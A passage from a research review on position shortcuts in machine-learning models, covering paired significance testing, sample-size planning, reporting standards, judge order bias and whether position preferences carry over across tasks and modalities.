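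Ok and colleagues show that when the options rotate through every slot, the position gap can't be larger than the flip rate. A large gap therefore means many flips, but many flips can also occur with a small gap. They recommend reporting the flip rate, how unevenly the changing answers are spread across the slots, and accuracy.

### Testing the same items twice

A researcher should use the same items before and after the move and compare each item with itself. Let b be the number of items that go from right to wrong, and c the number that go from wrong to right. Items that are right both times or wrong both times provide no evidence about whether accuracy rose or fell. McNemar's test therefore uses only b and c. In the version given in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), the test statistic is

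χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

If moving the target had no effect on accuracy, a value above 3.84 would occur in only about 5% of experiments.

Suppose a model answers 200 questions, and after the move 24 answers change from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 8 points, and χ² is 15²/32, or about 7.0, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If 50 answers had changed from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right, accuracy would have fallen by the same 8 points, but χ² would be only 15²/84, or about 2.7, because so many answers changed in both directions.

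The same reasoning helps a researcher decide how many items to use. Let d be the share of items expected to change between right and wrong, and δ the smallest drop in accuracy that the researcher wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% threshold, the approximate number of items is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / δ².

With d = 0.16 and δ = 0.08, as in the first case above, n is 7.85 × 0.16/0.0064, or about 200. Detecting a 4-point drop with the same d would require an n of almost 800. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), which uses an equivalent formula, notes that a study can still detect effects smaller than δ but will miss them more often. A pilot run can provide a rough value for d.

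Another way to plan is to count the changed items. *Qistas* (2026) calculates that a test needs about 30 of them to detect a three-to-one split reliably. The 24 losses and 8 gains in the example just meet that requirement.

Using the same items twice reduces the number of items needed. Kotawala (2026) found in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* that, when comparing language models on public leaderboards, a paired test typically needed less than half the number of items given by a formula for independent samples.

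But the formula assumes the items are independent. Two hundred robot trials in ten scenes provide less information than trials in 200 different scenes, because one unusual scene can affect 20 results. Kotawala examined the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Four were too small for the benchmark to resolve reliably, or six when the analysis allowed for similarities between questions on the same subject.

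A test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that a model is robust, because the sample may have been too small. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, discusses the same problem in claims that a compressed model works as well as the original. In 128 of the 145 comparisons where the two models had identical accuracy on a task, they got different items right.

Singh recommends declaring the largest acceptable difference in advance, then testing whether the true difference is smaller. The formula is similar, but 6.18 replaces 7.85 and the acceptable margin replaces δ. For a margin of 2 points and d = 0.16, it gives about 2,500 items, even assuming the true difference is zero. Showing that a model is robust can therefore take far more items than finding a large weakness.

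### What existing test suites leave out

He et al. conclude that their field has no unified protocol for comparing results across tasks. Their survey is mainly about language models, and the differences are even greater when robots and games are included. The table lists some of the main tests.

| Modality | Test | What it standardises | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | CoinRun with moved coins | The task and the reward | Whether the agent seeks a place or a direction |
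| Robots | LIBERO-PRO, Position | An exchange of objects in 40 tasks | A set distance, and where the arm went |
| Robots | LIBERO-Plus, Layout | Altered scenes for the same tasks | A separate score for moved targets |
| Screens | GUI-Perturbed | Four hand-checked versions of each page | A move that keeps size and style the same |
| Long inputs | Context Rot Evaluation | Middle or end, input length and surrounding text | The beginning of the input |
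| Document search | *PosIR* | 20 positions in ten languages | Moving the same evidence within a document |
| Multiple choice | Option rotation | Every option in every slot | The training place, and slot separate from letter |
| Judges | Chatbot answers in both orders | Both positions for each answer | A measure of noise, unless researchers add repeats |

LIBERO-PRO's other position test is better controlled because it moves only the target, and by set distances. But Singh and Kanjilal point out that it covers only the ten tasks in the Object suite and isn't included in the benchmark's public leaderboard.

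### A minimum report

Singh proposes a five-line reporting standard for compressed models, under which developers would declare a margin, run a paired test, report individual changes beside the net change, state the sample size the test required and release the result for each item. A relocation test also needs information about places. The table shows a minimum report that would suit any modality, filled in for Robot A with a few more invented details.

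| Entry | Robot A |
|---|---|
| Target and training place | Mug, on mark 1 in every demonstration |
| New place and distance | Mark 6, 40 cm away |
| What fills the old place | A bowl |
| Successes before and after the move | 190 and 100 of 200 |
| Individual changes after the move | 92 lost, 2 gained |
| Where the errors went | 84 to mark 1, 16 to marks 2–5 |
| Equal change with the target in place | 7 lost, 3 gained |
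| Repeat with no change | 4 lost, 4 gained |
| Evidence of ability at the new place | A copy trained on varied places succeeded in 188 of 200 trials |

For a multiple-choice test, the report would list the training place as the slot that most often held the right answer in the training data, or as "unknown". It would list the other slots as the new places and give the accuracy for each. It should also count switches between wrong options, which don't affect accuracy. For a document retriever, which ranks documents instead of choosing a place, the entry on errors could give the rank of the correct document for each position of the evidence. Releasing the result of every trial would let other researchers calculate whichever measure they prefer.

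Robot A's report requires at least 800 trials, plus those for the trained copy. A language model can run that many quickly, but a real arm is slow. It is still feasible on a real arm, since Wang, Shinde and colleagues ran 2,640 trials on a real robot. A smaller test could give the same entries with wider margins of error.

### Objections

Moving a target can change the task. He et al. give the example of an answer option that reads "A and C are both correct", which becomes false when the other options move. Researchers can rewrite or remove such items and should report how many they removed.

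In other cases, moving something changes the correct answer predictably. In *Who Is Left of Whom?*, Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026) swapped two objects in a scene, so that the correct answer changed from "right" to "left". They counted a pair as correct only if the model answered both versions correctly. Two language models that nearly always answered "left" or "above" got 50% of the original questions right but none of the pairs. If a move changes the correct answer unpredictably, as reordering the steps of a recipe might, a relocation test isn't suitable.

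Developers could also train their models on a public set of new places. This is a realistic concern because the program that makes the altered pages for *GUI-Perturbed* can produce training data as well as tests. Training on varied positions is the main remedy for a position shortcut, so it is acceptable in itself, but it becomes a problem if a model learns only the published places. Researchers can guard against this by publishing the procedure and drawing new places at random for each evaluation. If a model does much better at the published places than at the new ones, it has probably learned those particular places.

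A single score may not be comparable across modalities, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Scores can differ greatly even between two robot benchmarks built on the same tasks. *E0.5* (2026) reports that one robot model succeeded in 93% of the LIBERO-Plus trials based on the Object suite, which include many kinds of change, but in 8% of the trials in LIBERO-PRO's Position test of the same suite. There is also no way to convert a move of 20 cm into a number of answer slots.

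A minimum report allows a limited comparison between models, though it can't make these scores equivalent. If a model has several wrong places to choose from, researchers can check whether its errors cluster at the training place and whether moving the target hurts performance more than an equal change elsewhere. Robot A's 80 excess errors are 40% of its trials. A screen agent with the same percentage wouldn't necessarily have an equally strong shortcut, because the percentage also depends on how far the target moved and what the researchers put in its old place.

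## Whether one position shortcut predicts another

Researchers can use the term "position shortcut" to describe what happens when a game agent runs past a coin, a robot arm closes on an empty spot, or a retriever overlooks the end of a document. The shared term has predictive value only if researchers can use it to anticipate how an untested model will behave.

### What a predictive category has to do

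If "position shortcut" is a useful category, we should be able to predict the direction of a failure from facts available beforehand, such as where the target usually appeared in training. Results on one task should also help us predict results on another. For example, if a model does badly when the evidence in a document moves, we should have reason to expect trouble when a button moves.

Finally, the category "position shortcut" should allow better forecasts than a broader one, such as "spurious correlation" or "salient feature". Suppose one forecaster knows only that some easily noticed feature coincided with the target, and another also knows that the feature was a position. If both forecast equally well, the narrower category has no predictive advantage over the broader one.

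### Forecasting the direction

Researchers can best predict which position a model will favour when they control its training data. Yu and colleagues' retrievers favoured whichever part of a document had held the evidence in training, and Langosco and colleagues' maze agents went to the corner where the cheese had been. In CoinRun, however, knowing where the target was in training isn't enough to predict whether the agent will head for the end of the level or just keep moving right. It also isn't enough to predict how strong the shortcut will be, which can depend on whether a small share of training levels had the target elsewhere.

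Position shortcuts are harder to predict when nobody has arranged the data. In *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models*, Wu and Albreiki (2025) studied Long-CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. They kept one segment of a caption, masked the rest and moved the segment through six positions. Whichever segment they kept, the model found the right picture most often when that segment came first. Someone could have guessed this from the captions, which tend to begin with the most informative part.

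When Wu and Albreiki moved segments of pictures through seven positions, the model favoured the beginning and the end for five of the seven segments. A forecaster using the same reasoning would have expected the model to favour the centre, because that is usually the most informative part of a picture.

They also trained a version of Long-CLIP on captions with their sentences shuffled. Moving the first segment from the beginning to the end lowered accuracy by 19.9 points in this version and by 30.3 points in the original. The usual sentence order in captions therefore seems to explain part of the preference for beginnings. The rest may come from the architecture or from earlier training, because Long-CLIP builds on a model already trained on ordinary captions.

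### Predicting goals from training history

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* is the most developed attempt to forecast an agent's goals from its training. The researchers trained agents to find an object in mazes of 8 by 8 squares. The object had one of three colours and one of four shapes. Some agents trained on one object only, and others on one object and then another. The researchers trained 108 agents this way, then added 190 more, mainly to cover mazes that also contained a worthless object.

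They then tested every agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, if either. Some of the 276 pairs included colours and shapes that had never earned a reward. The agents' choices were orderly even though their training had not prepared them for most of the pairs. For each agent, the researchers used three quarters of the pairs to give every object a score, similar to a chess rating. These scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

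Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour, and the cross had the strongest influence. Preferences from earlier goals also persisted. An agent that learned to seek a blue diamond and then a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, as with a red diamond followed by a red cross, the agent's preference for red grew stronger but it developed only a weak preference for crosses, presumably because its preference for red already led it to the new goal.

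The researchers' forecasting method, latent policy gradients, gives each colour and shape a value. The value v of an object is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. In a maze with objects a and b, the predicted probability that the agent reaches a first is

P(a) = exp(v_a) / (exp(v_a) + exp(v_b) + 1),

where the 1 represents reaching neither object. The method then simulates training by adjusting these few values instead of the network's 4.8 million parameters. If the agent trains on a goal g with no other object present, the value of any object o changes by

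Δv_o = Δv_g × K(o, g) / K(g, g),

where K measures how similar the network treats two objects as being. A second stage of training starts from the values that the first stage produced.

The table shows what the researchers' fitted numbers imply for an agent that trains only on a red cross.

| Object | Value before training | K(o, g) / K(g, g) | Value after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross (the goal) | −1.38 | 1.00 | 1.43 |
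| Blue cross | −1.19 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Red ring | −2.03 | 0.25 | −1.34 |

In a maze with a blue cross and a red ring, this agent should reach the cross first 58% of the time, the ring first 9% of the time, and neither 33% of the time. The forecast is higher for the cross because the network treats objects with the same shape as more similar than objects with the same colour.

To test the method, the researchers fitted its 57 constants to some of the agents and predicted the choices of the others. They measured error by KL divergence, which is 0 for a perfect forecast. The average error was 0.153, compared with 0.368 for a forecast that gave all three outcomes equal chances. A version that considered only the last stage of training had an error of 0.207, so the earlier stage helps to predict an agent's goals. Ignoring the order of the stages raised the error only to 0.155.

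The method also worked on a new kind of training history. After the researchers fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, its error on agents with two stages was 0.185, about half that of the equal-chances forecast. They also report that it identified the preferred object in 88% of clear cases, but they calculated this figure on the agents they had used for fitting.

These results show that training history can predict goals, but not that it can predict position shortcuts. The features were colour and shape, and both the agent and the object started in random squares, so position could not predict the reward. Researchers could treat "top right corner" as another feature, but they would first have to train agents with objects in fixed places to find out how strongly it competes with colour and shape. They would also need to check other architectures and repeat the training runs,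 because this study used one kind of network and trained each agent only once.

### The same judge on different data

A position shortcut should carry over most easily from one data set to another when the model and the form of task stay the same. Position effects inside a model can be very stable. In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, the influence of each position in a given layer correlated above 0.99 across texts.

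Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, looked for similar stability in judges' decisions. Their judges scored one text at a time using a rubric, a list of scores from 1 to 5 with a description of each. Choosing a score this way resembles answering a multiple-choice question, so a judge might favour a particular position in the list. The researchers showed each text with the rubric in ten orders, so that every score appeared twice in every position. A judge that ignored position would therefore pick each position 20% of the time.

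The table shows the percentage of times six judges picked the first and the last position. HANNA contains stories, SummEval contains summaries, and the other two data sets contain chatbot answers.

| Judge | HANNA: first / last | SummEval: first / last | MT-Bench: first / last | Vicuna: first / last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.4 / 18.9 | 27.8 / 16.8 | 23.2 / 17.5 | 26.4 / 16.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.2 / 20.6 | 20.3 / 21.1 | 19.3 / 20.1 | 20.4 / 20.1 |
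| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.6 / 21.2 | 20.9 / 23.7 | 19.9 / 20.5 | 20.7 / 20.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17.4 / 24.3 | 18.4 / 22.9 | 17.4 / 22.8 | 19.2 / 21.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.3 / 24.9 | 21.6 / 24.3 | 20.3 / 21.3 | 23.1 / 19.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13.9 / 29.3 | 11.5 / 31.4 | 18.9 / 26.2 | 20.6 / 25.1 |

GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first position on all four data sets, while Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.5-27B favoured the last. For these judges, the direction on stories would have predicted the direction on summaries and chatbot answers. Judges with weaker preferences were less consistent. Gemma-3-12B switched from the last position to the first on Vicuna, and Qwen3.5-9B had no steady preference. Xu and colleagues call the direction consistent across data sets, which is too strong for these two judges.

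One judge's position preference doesn't predict another's, even when the models are from the same family. GPT-OSS-20B clearly favoured the first position, but GPT-OSS-120B had almost no preference. For comparisons of two texts, *DIAL* (2026) reports that estimated position effects differ between judges in both size and direction. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang and colleagues estimated how strongly three judges favoured the first slot when comparing the same summaries. The estimates were −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, where a negative number means that the judge favoured the second slot.

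### The same model with a different question

A model's position preference can also change when the question changes. In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) used the decision model Jev to repeat several published political science studies. In one, Jev chose the more knowledgeable of two explanations people gave of how interest rates change. In another, it chose the more uncertain of two predictions about what would happen if the United States did not raise its debt ceiling. Jev judged each pair in both orders.

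Jev favoured the second slot by 3.6 points on the probability scale on interest rates, but had almost no net preference (0.3 points) on the debt ceiling. Its flip rate, the share of pairs in which the winner changed with the order, was almost the same on both, at 8.8% and 8.5%. Denney and DiGiuseppe conclude that the position effect depends on the question and is not a fixed trait of the model. That seems right for the effect's direction, but Jev's susceptibility to order was similar in these two studies.

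When Denney and DiGiuseppe repeated identical requests, Jev changed 1.4% of its verdicts, so reordering added about 7 percentage points in each study. Lukassen and colleagues measured an excess of 8 points on pairs of chatbot answers. But when Song and colleagues reversed the options in difficult multiple-choice questions, Jev changed 24% of its choices. A forecast based on the comparisons would have been far too low, though the multiple-choice questions were harder and Song and colleagues used a slightly newer version of Jev.

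Limited evidence suggests that a model's preference for earlier or later items can also carry over between tasks. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026), Gemma 4 favoured earlier items, though the effect was at least five times as strong in some prompt versions as in others. *Tri-PvP* (2026) gave models an image, a recording and a text that conflicted, and varied their order. Gemma 4 generally relied on the text more when the text came first. It did the same with the recording in only one type of conflict, so its preference for early input wasn't general. Qwen2.5 consistently favoured whichever input came last.

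### Predicting individual flips

A model's internal state can also help predict which of its decisions depend on order. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) recorded the activations of four small judges just before they gave a verdict on a pair of answers. Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes an input. For each judge, the researchers trained a probe to predict from these numbers whether the judge would choose the other answer if the order were swapped. The probe received no information from the swapped version.

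The table shows the probes' AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen pair that flips than to one that doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5. The simpler predictor used the judge's stated confidence, its scores for the two verdicts, its choice in the original order and the lengths of the answers.

| Judge | Simpler predictor, JudgeBench | Probe, JudgeBench | Same probe method, MT-Bench |
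|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.578 | 0.640 | 0.685 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.668 | 0.762 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.776 | 0.850 | 0.853 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.508 | 0.621 | 0.734 |

Shaik and colleagues trained each probe on all the JudgeBench pairs, then tested it on MT-Bench without further adjustment. The probes still worked, so whatever they detect isn't specific to one benchmark. However, each judge had its own probe, and the researchers did not test one judge's probe on another judge.

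The probes predict whether a verdict will flip but not which slot the judge favours. They may mainly detect that two answers are hard for the judge to separate. Jev's own probabilities suggest this is a large part of the explanation. In the interest-rate study, where Jev could also declare a tie, it gave its chosen option a probability below 50% on about a fifth of the pairs. Those pairs produced 84% of the flips. None of the more than 12,000 pairs with a probability above 95% flipped. Flips also depend on the choice of prompt, which accounted for about 40% of the variation in Lukassen and colleagues' study.

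The closeness of the two options may therefore be a better guide to where order will change a verdict than the model's results on other position tests.

### From one modality to another

No published study appears to correlate position bias across modalities for a large set of models. Some studies test the same models on more than one kind of input, but they compare very few models or don't calculate a correlation.

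*Who is in the Spotlight* (2025) comes closest. The researchers gave four models a question with three pieces of evidence, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that piece between the beginning, middle and end. The evidence was text, charts, or text paired with images. The table shows the position gap in points and the position with the highest accuracy.

| Model | Text | Charts | Text with images |
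|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 3.6, beginning | 4.1, beginning | 4.6, beginning |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 3.7, beginning | 3.2, end | 3.8, end |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 2.1, beginning | 2.4, beginning | 2.9, beginning |
| GPT-4o | 5.7, beginning | 10.7, end | 5.4, beginning |

All four models did best with text evidence at the beginning, but two did best with charts at the end. A model's best position for text therefore predicted its best position for charts in only two of the four cases.

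The size of the gap looks more consistent, since Llama has the smallest gap and GPT-4o the largest in every column. The rank correlation between the text and chart gaps is 0.8, but with only four models, a correlation at least that high would occur by chance one time in six. The correlation also depends on the formula, and drops to 0.2 with PSI instead of the position gap.

Even on two text tasks, models can rank differently. For the eight models that Li and colleagues tested, the English results imply a rank correlation of 0.39 between the average multiple-choice gap and the gap on questions with 20 documents. Without Qwen3-1.7B, which had the largest gap on both tasks, the correlation drops to 0.07. Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but these results give little reason to use one gap to predict the other.

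One of Lin and colleagues' audio models is a more direct counterexample, because it favoured a slot in spoken questions that it avoided in written ones. Long-CLIP's preferences also differ between captions and pictures, which is further evidence against a single preference for every kind of input.

### Is position more than a salient feature?

One reason to treat position shortcuts as a separate category is practical. "Spurious correlation" covers grass behind cows, metal tokens on X-rays and much else, so a tester can't tell from the term what to change. A tester checking for a position shortcut knows to move the target and see whether the model follows it. The term also suggests a remedy, varying the target's position in training, which has helped game agents, retrievers and robots despite their different inputs and architectures.

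There is also some evidence that models are unusually likely to rely on position over other features. In Shinoda and colleagues' question-answering experiments, models did best on the test questions that only the position shortcut could solve. If models usually favored position in other modalities too, knowing that the coinciding feature was a position would help a forecaster predict whether a model would rely on it. Nobody seems to have run the comparison in games or robots.

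However, shortcuts detected by the same test don't necessarily share a cause. A relocation test detects learned coincidences, effects of architecture and choices between nearly equal options. Architecture isn't an obvious common factor either. *PosIR*, for instance, found no clear link between retrievers' position sensitivity and their main design features.

The shared remedy is less distinctive than it seems, because varying a misleading feature in training is the standard response to any spurious correlation. It isn't always enough for position, as the shuffled captions showed. At test time, averaging over the ten rubric orders evened out the effect of position for all of Xu and colleagues' judges. But compared with repeating one order ten times, it clearly improved agreement with human ratings in only 8 of 12 combinations of judge and data set. The most biased judges benefited most consistently.

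A more serious objection is that researchers often apply the label after seeing the result. They can call an error a position shortcut if the model goes to the position used in training, or a built-in preference if it goes elsewhere. Because the two labels together fit almost any error, researchers can't use them to predict errors unless they choose between them before the test.

Published cases are also a poor guide to how often a coincidence in training leads to a shortcut. Suppose researchers train 100 models with the target always in one place, and 30 of them still go there after the target moves. Predicting that a model will go back would be wrong 70% of the time, but someone who read only about the 30 failures would think the prediction was nearly always right. A fair count has to include models that avoid the shortcut, such as one of Kayhan and van Gemert's networks, which learned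 from the same lopsided pictures as the others but was unaffected when the arrangement was reversed.

For now, the evidence supports using the category of position shortcuts mainly to predict the direction of a model's failures. A researcher can do this fairly well when they know where the relevant content appeared in training and have reason to think the model relied on that position. There is much weaker evidence that a shortcut in one modality predicts a shortcut in another.

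### A study that could decide

For a stronger test, researchers would train models on tasks in several modalities, such as retrieving documents, picking up simulated objects, clicking buttons and answering multiple-choice questions. For each task, they would train three copies of each model, with the target mostly in one place, mostly in another, or spread evenly. They would also train copies in which colour, wording or some other feature coincided with the target as often as position did in the first two copies. They would test each model before this training to see what preferences it already had.

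Before moving any target, the researchers would publish forecasts for every copy, giving the probability that its errors would go to each place. One forecast would use the training place. A rival forecast would be based on how strongly the model relies on features in general, with position treated as an ordinary feature, perhaps using a version of latent policy gradients. A base-rate forecast would use only the errors of the evenly trained copies. The researchers would report the results for every copy, including those that followed the target.

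They could score each forecast by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the place where an error actually went. Suppose there are five wrong places and the base-rate forecast gives each of them 20%. The training-place forecast gives 60% to the training place and 10% to each of the others. If a share p of the errors goes to the training place, the training-place forecast scores better when

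p ln 0.6 + (1 − p) ln 0.1 > ln 0.2,

which requires p to be above about 0.39. If only 30% of the errors went to the training place, that would still be more than chance, but the confident forecast would lose to the base rate.

Testing for carry-over requires many models that can each do more than one of the tasks. A study would need about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between susceptibility in two modalities, and about 85 to have the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. Using small models would reduce the cost, but the results might not apply to larger ones. The analysis would also have to control for general ability, because weak models tend to be more sensitive to position and could produce a correlation by doing badly at everything.

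Some results would count clearly against the category. If errors went to the training place no more often than the base rate predicted, knowing that place wouldn't help forecast them. If it did help within each task, but a model's susceptibility in one modality didn't predict its susceptibility in another, "position shortcut" would name similar-looking failures that researchers had to investigate separately. If susceptibility to colour or wording shortcuts in one modality predicted position failures in another at least as well as susceptibility to position shortcuts did, "salient feature" would be the better description.

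Some of the materials are already public: Yu and colleagues' position-controlled training sets, and the code and data for latent policy gradients. Researchers could start by putting the goal object in a fixed corner of those mazes during training, publishing a forecast for each agent, and then moving the object.
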